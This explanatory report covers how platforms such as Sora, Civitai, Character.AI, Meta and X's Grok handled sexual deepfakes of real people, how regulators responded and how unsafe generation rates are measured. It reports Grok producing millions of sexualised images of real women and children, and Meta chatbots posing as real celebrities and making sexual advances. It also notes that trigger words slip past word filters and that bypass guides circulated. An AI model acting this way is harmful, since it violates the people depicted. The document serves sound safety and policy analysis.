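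OpenAI tried to solve this problem in Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos launched on 30 September 2025. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) describes the main safeguard, a feature called characters. A person who wanted to appear in videos could create a character from their own appearance and voice, decide who could use it, and withdraw that permission at any time. They could also see and delete any video that included their character, even other users' unpublished drafts.

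At launch, OpenAI also restricted uploads of all videos and of pictures showing realistic people, according to its *Sora 2 System Card*. This restriction was essential to protecting private people. A classmate who had never created a character was hard to depict, because words alone can't specify an unknown face, so the platform did not need a classifier to predict whether the classmate had consented.

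Famous people were harder to protect, probably because the model had learned what many of them looked like. OpenAI said it took measures to block depictions of public figures who had not created characters, but users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that after he raised the matter, OpenAI issued a joint statement with him, SAG-AFTRA and talent agencies in October 2025 about stronger protections.

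Living people had to agree before their likenesses were used, but the dead can't create characters or refuse permission, so their families had to object. OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his family complained, and said that representatives of other public figures could ask it not to use their likenesses, according to CP24's *OpenAI's Sora bans Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes after his family complained* (2025). AP (2026) reports that OpenAI cracked down on videos of public figures only after an outcry from estates and an actors' union. Some American states have no right of publicity, which protects people against unauthorised use of their likeness (*Forgiveness Before Permission*), so the law is an uneven substitute for such rules.

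OpenAI later relaxed the restriction on photographs. Its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), published on 23 March, allowed users to make videos from photos of family and friends if they declared that everyone shown had consented. OpenAI applied stricter limits to these videos than to those with characters, and stricter ones still if the photo included children. But the declaration came from the person making the video, who may have a reason to lie. Only people with characters had the right to see other users' drafts, so someone in an uploaded photo might not learn of a video until it had spread.

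The next day, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, and the app has been unavailable since 26 April 2026. The company cited its priorities and the demand for computing power, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) adds that downloads had fallen 45% by January. The closure is therefore poor evidence that consent controls can't work, and the looser rule for photographs was in force too briefly to show much either. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported that the company intends to bring Sora back.

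## What changes when users build the chatbots and models themselves?

OpenAI could enforce Sora's consent rules because the model ran only on the company's own servers. On some other platforms, users post their own generative systems. Character.AI's users write chatbots for one another. On Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, users post add-ons that teach a model a new face, costume or drawing style. Each chatbot or add-on can be used to produce any number of conversations or pictures.

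Cleaning the base model's training data is much less effective when users can train the model further. Even if a company removes every photograph of an actress from that data, a user can teach the model her face with about twenty photographs. Fine-tuning can also bring back a concept that engineers have erased. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, studied Civitai and concluded that better base datasets have limited effect on the add-ons users create, because users train them on small, mostly undisclosed datasets.

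The base model's training data still matters for whatever the add-on doesn't supply. An add-on trained only on portraits relies on the base model to draw the body, so it is less useful for abuse if the base model draws nudity badly. But a second add-on can supply what the base model lacks.

### What a host can check

A chatbot persona consists mainly of written instructions, which a guardrail model can screen before the chatbot goes public. An image add-on is a file of numbers. The host can scan the training pictures first if the user trains the add-on on the host's servers, but it never receives them if the user trains at home and uploads only the finished file. Wagner and Cetinic were still able to read some training metadata from such files.

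The host can also read the add-on's name and description. *Monet* (Zihao Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), which is unrelated to the image collection of that name, used GPT-5 to judge from public descriptions whether each of 28,948 image models on eight sharing sites advertised a harmful use. Measured against two experts' labels for 500 models, GPT-5 had a recall of 93.7% and a precision of 88.2%. The experts judged the same descriptions, so these figures don't show how many uploaders hid what their models were for.

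Testing sample outputs can reveal a model's hidden purpose, but only with the right prompts. The researchers generated pictures with 170 of the models they had classed as harmful, and had a vision-language model rate the pictures' harmfulness from 1 to 5. The models averaged 3.12 on a standard set of 34 harmful prompts, barely above the 3.07 average for ordinary base models. Their average rose to 3.42 on prompts that matched each model's advertised purpose. A host that runs the same general test on every upload could easily miss a model's particular purpose.

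### How an add-on learns a face

Most of these add-ons use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. If *W* is the table of weights in one layer, the add-on supplies two much thinner tables, *B* and *A*:

new weights = *W* + *B* × *A*

Suppose *W* has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, which makes nine million weights. If *B* has 3,000 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 3,000 columns, together they contain 96,000 numbers, about 1% as many.

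Training works as it does for the base model, but it uses only pictures of the person and changes only *A* and *B*. The base model can already draw faces, clothes and lighting, so the add-on only has to learn what distinguishes this face from others. The captions usually link the face to a trigger word, which users later include in their prompts. That word may have little to do with what the add-on draws, so a filter that looks for forbidden words can miss these prompts.

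*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that many makers had trained their add-ons on as few as 20 pictures, while some of the most popular add-ons used about 200. One online tutorial advertised training in 15 minutes on a home computer with a powerful graphics card. An illustrator can use the same method to teach a model their own style.

### Counting models of real people

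Civitai let uploaders tag a model "Celebrity", and an initial check by Hawkins and colleagues suggested that nearly all models with this tag were meant to make realistic pictures of identifiable people. They counted 34,439 such models up to December 2024, with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. The download count doesn't measure users or pictures, since one person can download many models and each model can make unlimited pictures. Some of the people depicted were barely famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

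About 15% of the 221,000 add-ons that Wagner and Cetinic collected from Civitai imitated a particular person, which gives a similar total of roughly 33,000.

To find out whom the models depict, Hawkins and colleagues collected a smaller dataset of 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out those with few downloads. They labelled these versions by hand from their names and descriptions. Of the 2,083 that depicted identifiable people, 96% depicted women.

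The evidence of sexual intent is less direct. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" but well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason not to advertise that use. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't generate pictures, so they can't say what people did with the models. Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind during the study, and Google's image models compete with open ones. However, the count's close agreement with Wagner and Cetinic makes it more credible.

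### How payment companies changed Civitai's rules

Civitai first tried to keep real people and sexual content apart. 404 Media reported that the site's own image generator blocked prompts that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms. But the site still hosted models of real people as long as the example pictures were not sexual, and anyone could download one and run it on their own computer without the filter.

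Civitai also let users offer its virtual currency to have others make models and pictures for them. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, examined 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. They found 323 for pictures or models of real people, 289 of them women. Twenty-four of the 323 were openly sexual.

Civitai banned requests for depictions of real people in August 2024, but users kept posting them. The site was supposed to display a notice limiting the use of a real person's likeness, but the notice appeared on only 14 of the 24 sexual requests. When other users objected to one request, the poster replied that the pictures showed their wife, and the woman pictured had no way to confirm or deny this on the site.

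Payment companies then forced much broader changes. In April 2025, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content and stopped creators from earning money from content that depicted real people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai lost its card processor anyway, and from 23 May users could no longer buy its currency by card (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*).

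On 22 May, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and pictures of real people, even innocent ones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". It also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a US law against non-consensual intimate images signed by President Trump that week. Civitai said it was working on ways to verify consent, which might allow some of these models to return. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that a similar site, Tensor.Art, also restricted pornographic and celebrity models under pressure from payment processors.

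### What the ban achieved

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, but its users had already begun copying them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 had reappeared on Hugging Face under names that did not reveal whom they depicted. The reporter may not have found every copy. Hugging Face did not respond to questions.

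The reporter worked from Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models, which included each file's digital fingerprint. Hosts could share such lists and block exact copies, much as they do with known CSAM. Zihao Wang and colleagues recommend something similar. In their data, which runs to May 2026, they found 997 harmful models that Civitai had removed but that were still available through an archive site, about 12% of the harmful models they found there.

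They also report that the number of new harmful models on Civitai barely changed after the April rules, from 451 in April 2025 to 446 in May. The ban on depicting real people came late in May, so we can learn little from these counts about its effect. Their count of harmful models includes any model in a category that at least one of seven sites restricts, so many of these models may have complied with Civitai's rules.

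Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, looked for signs that the activity had moved elsewhere. They analysed 282,154 posts from a forum thread where people made sexual fakes of real women, and found a brief rise in mentions of models and other tools in July and August 2025. They call this "possible displacement", but their data starts in June, after the ban, so they could not compare the rise with activity before the ban. One user complained of being unable to find models of two celebrities since the ban, which suggests that it made such models harder for some people to find.

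The ban therefore probably made these models harder to find, especially for casual users, but determined users could still get many of them. None of these studies measured how many abusive pictures people made before and after the ban, so its effect on victims is unknown.

### Character.AI and its younger users

Character.AI's users build chatbots by writing instructions, sometimes with light fine-tuning, according to *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025). In October 2024, people spent over an hour a day on the site on average. Several parents sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to their children's suicides or self-harm.

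In November 2025, Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat. The company said this was the right step given the questions people had raised about how teenagers should use the technology. It can apply this rule without judging every persona, but it has to work out which users are minors, and the rule doesn't change adults' conversations.

A host has to check conversations as well as personas, as Roblox does for developers' characters. The catalogue includes characters with names such as "Toxic Girlfriend" and "Alice the Bully", which a host could easily find and remove. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) deliberately avoided these and tested two popular, neutral companions with simulated users. Most replies were neutral or caring in tone, but in the type of reply where harm was most concentrated, 60.3% of answers to users who expressed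 a risky intention were harmful.

The way a user builds a persona also affects its safety. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) gave language models various personalities and tested them with about 380 harmful prompts. A conscientious, agreeable persona was among the safest when described in the prompt. When created by shifting the internal numbers of a Llama model, the same persona complied with harmful requests more often than any other, including one based on malicious traits. A platform that offers more than one way to build a character should test each method.

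By July 2026, Character.AI was moving into microdramas (short soap operas for phones) with characters that viewers can talk to (Yildirim, 2026, *Character.AI’s Latest Bet Is Microdramas That Talk Back*).

### Celebrity chatbots at Meta

Meta also gave users tools to make chatbots for its apps. In August 2025, Reuters reported that dozens of chatbots on Meta's services used the names and likenesses of celebrities, including Taylor Swift and Scarlett Johansson, without permission. Users had made many of them, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two of Swift. In Reuters' tests, the chatbots often claimed to be the real person and made sexual advances. Some produced realistic pictures of the celebrities in underwear.

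Meta told Reuters that its tools should not have made the intimate pictures and blamed poor enforcement of its rules. It said celebrity characters were acceptable if their makers labelled them as parodies, but Reuters found some without a label. Meta removed about a dozen of the chatbots shortly before the report appeared. In January 2026, it announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version with parental controls. Like Character.AI's restriction, this protects minors but not the people whom the chatbots imitate.

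### Who is responsible?

Suppose one person trains an add-on on a neighbour's holiday photos and posts it, and a second person downloads it and makes a nude picture of the neighbour. The second person is most obviously to blame because they chose to make the picture, but they may be anonymous and using a home computer that no platform can monitor. Medeiros and colleagues point out that the Take It Down Act covers people who post such pictures and platforms that host them, but not those who supply the tools or teach others to use them.

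The host of the add-on can see and remove it before the harm occurs. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts require evidence of consent for any model of a real person and ban users who break the rules. Banning the most active uploaders would have some effect, since one user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models, but nearly half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

Makers of base models can set conditions on their use. In July 2025, Stability AI prohibited sexually explicit uses of its models, and Civitai withdrew Stability AI's core models from its image generator (Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025)). Such a rule works on businesses that want to comply with their licences, but the maker can't easily enforce it against someone using a downloaded copy. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest filtering more sexual content out of training data, but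 expect limited benefit because models are so easy to fine-tune.

Supporters of open sharing can point out that most shared models are unrelated to abuse. Of the 15,349 models that Hawkins and colleagues labelled, about 84% had names and descriptions that gave no sign they were meant for sexual content or pictures of real people. Artists can adapt open models to their own work without a company's permission. Researchers can examine and change them, which is why much of the research on guidance and concept erasure used Stable Diffusion. Even a model of a real person can have a good use. The copies on Hugging Face included two models of Vladimir Putin, which 404 Media noted could be used to mock or criticise him.

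These benefits are a good reason not to ban add-ons in general, but they don't require a host to publish models of private people who haven't agreed. A consent rule with an exception for satire of politicians would preserve nearly all the benefits. Leaving the decision to payment companies is cruder, because they answer to neither the victims nor the artists, and their pressure led Civitai to remove harmless pictures of real people too.

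Character.AI and Meta have less reason to blame their users. A user writes the persona, but the company generates every reply on its own servers, so it can check each one and stop the conversation.

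## What happened when X let users edit other people's photographs with Grok?

Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, runs on the servers of its maker, xAI, so the company could have checked every picture before publishing it. Elon Musk founded xAI, which also owns X. On 29 December 2025, X launched a feature that let users edit photographs, including ones other people had posted, by sending an instruction to Grok's public account. Grok then posted the altered version on X, where the person in the photo and all their followers could see it.

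### From launch to restriction

Requests surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. From then until 8 January, Grok posted about 4.4 million images, roughly 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Many users asked it to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in sexual poses. Some of the women were well-known musicians or actresses, and others seemed to be ordinary users of the site. On 5 January, one woman wrote "Immediately delete this" about a picture of herself.

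X at first held its users responsible. In early January, its Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports. On 6 January, the company's head of product announced record engagement on X without mentioning the images.

On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), X limited Grok's image generation on its platform to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of pictures. On 14 January, it announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users (Gilmour, 2026, *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*). X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content, and that it removed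 such material and, where necessary, reported accounts seeking child abuse material to the police. Neither X nor xAI answered the New York Times's request for comment.

The second restriction applied only to Grok's account on X. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual content in private.

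In June 2026, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting around the January restrictions were also circulating publicly. xAI removed the links Wired had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). The pictures show that xAI had not cleared its own site, but they do not prove that the restrictions had failed, because users could have made some of them before January. Clubic adds that SpaceX, which had taken over xAI by then, put Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million in its IPO filing.

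### Two estimates of the number of images

The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that researches online hate, made separate estimates.

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000, posted from 1 to 7 January | 20,000, chosen at random |
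| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |
| Images that appeared to show children | No estimate | 101 in the sample, or about 23,000 in total |

The newspaper used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and journalists checked a selection by hand. CCDH also used an AI tool, and classed 12,995 of its 20,000 images as sexualised, according to the table reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Musk had sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January. The newspaper's separate analysis makes it harder to discount the CCDH estimate as the work of a hostile campaign group.

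In an earlier count covering a single day in early January, the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is about 160,000 a day, similar to the daily averages of 200,000 from the New York Times estimate and 270,000 from CCDH's. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

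Much of the gap between 41% and 65% could come from what each team counted. CCDH's definition included any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The picture of Musk in a bikini would probably meet that definition.

The number of people whose pictures were altered without consent is unknown, and neither estimate measures it. CCDH did not examine the prompts, so its total also includes images of invented people and any that users requested of themselves. The New York Times also classified finished images. Still, the complaints from women and the many requests to undress people in real photographs show that the abuse was widespread.

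CCDH's figure of 23,000 images of children is a central estimate, not a minimum. It rests on 101 images, so sampling error affects it much more than the 65% figure. It also includes children in swimwear, and not every such picture meets the legal definition of CSAM. Suzanne Vergnolle, who has studied the case under EU law, therefore goes further than the estimate supports when she writes that users generated at least 23,000 CSAM images (Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

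### Which safeguards were missing, late or partial?

Even on the lower estimate, more than two in five images were sexualised, which is hard to explain by a few determined users getting around good filters. xAI has not published enough to show which prompt and output checks it had in December. Any checks it had either did not detect these pictures or allowed them.

Even a mediocre output filter would have blocked most of the sexualised images Grok generated. On CCDH's figures, a filter with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate would have blocked about 2.7 million of them and wrongly blocked about 32,000 other images. Its precision would have been 99% because the unwanted images were so common, whereas filters usually have to find rare violations.

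However, a classifier only enforces the policy its owner chose. On 14 January, 16 days after the launch, X announced its rule against showing real people in revealing clothing. Before then, a filter that detected only nudity would have allowed a picture of a stranger in a bikini.

X could also have prevented much of the abuse without a classifier. It knew which account had posted a photograph and which account wanted to edit it, so it could have let people edit only photographs they had posted. A user could still have copied a stranger's photo and uploaded it, but that takes more effort, and X could have looked for copies. OpenAI had launched Sora three months earlier with a restriction on uploading realistic pictures of people.

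X also had no pause before publication. Grok's account posted its pictures publicly without the user having to decide whether to share them, and X could have checked them first but did not. Generating the pictures privately would not have prevented all the harm, as Grok's own app shows, but it would have kept them from appearing automatically in front of the victim's friends.

X was late to limit these edits to paying users. The limit reduced the number of edits, and payment details may make users easier to identify, but anyone willing to pay could still make the same edits. Engadget described this as turning the problem into a premium feature.

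On 15 January, a week after the sampling period ended, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. If the sample is representative, between 6,000 and 7,000 such images would still have been accessible across the site. CCDH also found that an image could remain available at its direct web address after X removed the post. Deleting a post therefore has to include deleting the image file. Hash matching could have helped X find reposted copies.

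### Claims about training data and staffing

One lawsuit against xAI accuses the company of training Grok on CSAM, and another claims that it failed to use "industry-standard guardrails". Vergnolle cites both as examples of poor safety measures, but they are plaintiffs' claims, not court findings. The large number of harmful images Grok produced supports the claim about guardrails. It is much weaker evidence that Grok was trained on CSAM, because a model can produce CSAM without having trained on any, and here users supplied the photographs.

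If xAI trained Grok on CSAM, it seriously wronged the children in those images and could have made Grok better at producing more of it. But removing the material from the training data would not have stopped Grok from editing a photograph of a classmate to show them in a bikini.

Vergnolle also mentions a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million in the last quarter of that year. She concludes that xAI removed its guardrails, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The late restrictions fit that explanation, but they don't prove that these were xAI's motives.

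### The European inquiry and X's risk reports

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an inquiry into whether X had done this for Grok. The inquiry covers the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to people's physical and mental well-being (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

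The Commission is also examining whether X sent it a special risk report before adding Grok's functions. The DSA requires this report when a new function will have a critical impact on a platform's risks. X therefore had to consider how people might misuse photo editing before launching it. A useful assessment would include trying the obvious misuse, such as asking the tool to undress a stranger, and counting how often it produced the image.

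Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok. She argues that they should have covered it as either part of X or a related system, even if X might call the chatbot a separate service. Her argument is strongest for the editing feature, since users sent their requests on X and Grok posted the results there. It would be harder to apply to pictures that someone makes in the separate app and that never reach X.

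The reports also treated protecting minors mainly as checking ages and controlling children's access to the site. These measures don't protect a child who has no account but appears in a parent's photograph. One report called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a low risk.

The inquiry was still open when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026. The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act* notes that opening proceedings does not predetermine their outcome. The problem of sexual deepfakes on X is wider than Grok. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, quotes a post that invites readers to see a neighbour without clothes, and says X blocked his organisation's research on the subject. Making Grok safer would not remove other people's advertisements for such tools.

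### Britain's inquiry and new rules

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. The investigation covered X's duties under the Online Safety Act to update its risk assessment before any significant change to the service, take steps to keep users from encountering CSAM and non-consensual intimate images, and remove illegal content quickly once it knows about it (Ofcom, 2026). The duties on illegal content had already applied since 17 March 2025, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*.

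To meet its duties under the UK's Online Safety Act, a platform needs reporting tools that people can easily find, enough trained moderators, and systems that take illegal content down quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

The Act has a large gap, however. In a February update, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the stand-alone Grok service. The Act generally doesn't cover a chatbot's pictures if the chatbot makes them without searching the internet and users can't share them with one another on the service. Pornographic images are an exception, but the Act only requires the service to check users' ages, which doesn't protect the person shown. The platform duties on illegal content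 would therefore apply to a picture made on X but not to the same picture made on the stand-alone service.

Other British rules partly fill the gap. The data protection regulator opened its own investigation of X and xAI, covering how they developed Grok and whether it had safeguards against harmful images made from personal data. On 6 February, it became illegal to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent. The Home Office's police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), describes new offences of making or supplying tools for creating fake intimate images.

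Ofcom also planned to test X and Grok itself in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. Such testing is a valuable addition to a company's written answers because a safeguard described in a risk assessment can fail in practice. However, an audit in February could not reproduce how Grok had behaved in early January.

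On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content and to complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert. The narrower scope appears to leave out the original questions about children's access to pornography. Meanwhile, Ofcom tightened the rules for all platforms. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading. In November, it announced stronger requirements on child sexual abuse material (Ofcom, *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026).

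### The EU ban on nudification systems

On 2 December 2026, the EU began to apply a ban on the generators themselves (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make CSAM.

It is illegal to supply a tool built for that purpose. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the test for general tools, whose makers break the law if the forbidden output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification and the tool lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. After January 2026, a company could not easily argue that it was unable to foresee people misusing a photo editor.

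The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced the ban, suggests that those safeguards could include data cleaning, training a model to refuse, checks on prompts and outputs, limits on use, abuse detection, and a way to report and remove content. A company doesn't have to adopt all of them, but it must match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when people use foreseeable workarounds.

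A company can hardly demonstrate this without running the kinds of requests that abusers make, including known workarounds, and counting how many succeed. It must also correct reported misuse, so public guides to bypassing Grok's restrictions should lead to a fix. The preamble sets no maximum rate of unsafe generations. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

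Testing for CSAM could itself be a crime, which also hampers developers who build filters for it. The preamble allows legitimate testing of whether a system complies with the ban, but only where national law provides a defence. A company working in several EU countries may therefore need legal advice in each before testing.

The ban would not cover much of what Grok made in January. For adults, it applies to exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, and the preamble excludes realistic pictures of partly nude people whose intimate parts are covered. The ban would therefore allow an ordinary bikini edit, though other laws might not. This narrow scope protects uses such as virtual clothes fitting, but a company could also comply with the ban and still let users make humiliating pictures of a classmate.

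Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new ban when it could have enforced the DSA more vigorously. There is good reason to have both laws because they cover different things. The DSA can address a flood of bikini pictures as a risk to women on the platform, and the ban can reach a separate app that publishes nothing. The laws also depend on each other, because the Commission itself enforces the ban for AI built into a very large platform, and under the preamble it first examines the platform's DSA risk assessment. If X leaves Grok out of its reports, the Commission lacks that intended starting point.

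National authorities are the main enforcers for other systems. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). For large companies, the limit is the higher figure. A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the law, but the result shows that not all websites will withdraw voluntarily.

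*The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that the Commission has also demanded that Apple, Google and Meta explain how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms. In January, Apple and Google kept Grok in their app stores despite an open letter from 28 women's groups and other organisations, although both had removed similar apps by other developers.

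### Removal on request in the United States

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. It gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a way for the person shown, or someone acting for them, to request removal. The platform must then remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these removal rules, which had not yet taken effect when Grok's images spread in January 2026.

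This would help with the pictures that X left online, including the image files that remained after it deleted the posts. But the Act does not require a company to assess or test a generator before launch, and its definition of an intimate image would exclude most bikini edits. The victim also has to find the picture first. The Act allows 48 hours for removal, and at the average rate CCDH estimated, Grok would post another 550,000 sexualised images in that time.

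## How can anyone tell whether the safeguards work?

To comply with the EU ban, a company must be able to show that its safeguards work, so it needs to measure their effects. It can count how often its model produces forbidden content from a set of test prompts, and estimate how much forbidden content reaches people on the platform. It can also compare results with and without a particular safeguard to learn whether that safeguard caused any improvement.

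One of these measurements can look good while another looks bad. A model may fail a test of the worst prompts its testers could find, yet cause little harm on a platform where hardly anyone writes such prompts. Harm on a platform can also fall because a group of abusers has moved elsewhere, even if no safeguard has improved.

### What an unsafe generation rate means

The unsafe generation rate is the share of a model's outputs that a judge considers unsafe:

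unsafe generation rate = outputs judged unsafe ÷ all outputs

*No Safe Dose* defines the rate of unsafe outputs as a probability that depends on the model, the prompts and the judge, so readers can't interpret the rate unless they know which prompts and judge were used. In the paper's experiment, switching to harmless prompts or to another judge could change the rate more than filtering the data did.

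It also matters whether the tester counts images or prompts. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) generates ten images from each prompt and reports both the share of unsafe images and the share of prompts with at least one unsafe image. If every image had an independent 10% chance of being unsafe, the rate would be 10% by image and 65% by prompt. The rate by prompt better describes what happens when a user keeps trying until something gets through, while the rate by image shows how much unsafe material the output filter has to handle.

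Refusals can change the rate just as much. Suppose a service receives 1,000 bad prompts, refuses 800 and makes 200 images, 40 of them unsafe. Its unsafe rate is 20% of images but 4% of prompts. A service that refused fewer prompts could have a lower rate per image and still produce more unsafe images.

Finally, a test can cover the model alone or the whole service. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared seven public image models with all external filters switched off, to measure the models' own tendencies. The results are useful to a company choosing a base model, but too pessimistic as an estimate of what users would get from a service that checks prompts and outputs.

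### One benchmark in detail

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark of 6,432 prompts for testing image models. Its 14 categories of forbidden content are based on the usage policies of four image generators and three technology companies. They include drug crimes, company logos and political figures, as well as sex and violence.

The researchers collected 12,251 prompts from older datasets, descriptions of copyrighted pictures and a language model, which also rewrote all of them to be clearer. A program removed near-duplicates, and people checked the category labels. The researchers then tried the prompts on the models Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and dropped those that failed to produce the intended content.

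This selection makes the benchmark demanding. The researchers found that 74% of images made from their prompts were risky, compared with 32% for the real users' prompts that Schramowski and colleagues had used to test Safe Latent Diffusion.

The researchers score a model by generating two images per prompt and counting the prompt as successful if either image is risky. A small vision-language model judges the images using a description of what to look for in each case, such as a particular logo. It was 91.8% accurate, much more accurate than earlier detectors.

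Zhang and colleagues tested eight open models, which produced risky images for 77% to 92% of the prompts. Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest rate, partly because the researchers had selected prompts that produced risky images with that model. They conclude that more capable models are riskier. HiDream, a strong model that was not used to choose the prompts, reached 90%, which gives their conclusion some support.

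The averages don't show the large differences between categories. PixArt had the lowest average, at 77%. It produced explicit pornography for only 21% of the relevant prompts but scenes of weapons and conflict for 93%. A platform that chose PixArt for its low average would get good protection against pornography but almost none against violence.

Zhang and colleagues also put several filters around Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured the share of prompts that still succeeded:

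| Filter | Prompts that produced a risky image |
|---|---:|
| None | 79.0% |
| List of forbidden words | 11.9% |
| Text classifier | 17.0% |
| LAION's classifier for sexual images | 66.2% |
| Q16, a broader image classifier | 51.0% |
| All four together | 8.9% |

The word list scored best of the single filters, but the researchers wrote it to cover the risks in their benchmark, after finding that existing lists missed too many of them. A fair test would use prompts the researchers hadn't read when they wrote the list. The benchmark also contains no acceptable prompts, so a filter that blocked every request would get a perfect score of zero, and the table can't show how many harmless requests the word list would block.

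### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge misses some unsafe images and flags some acceptable ones, so the rate it reports is usually wrong. A tester who knows how often the judge makes each mistake can correct for them. The observed rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Statisticians call one minus the false positive rate the specificity. Solving for the true rate gives:

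true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

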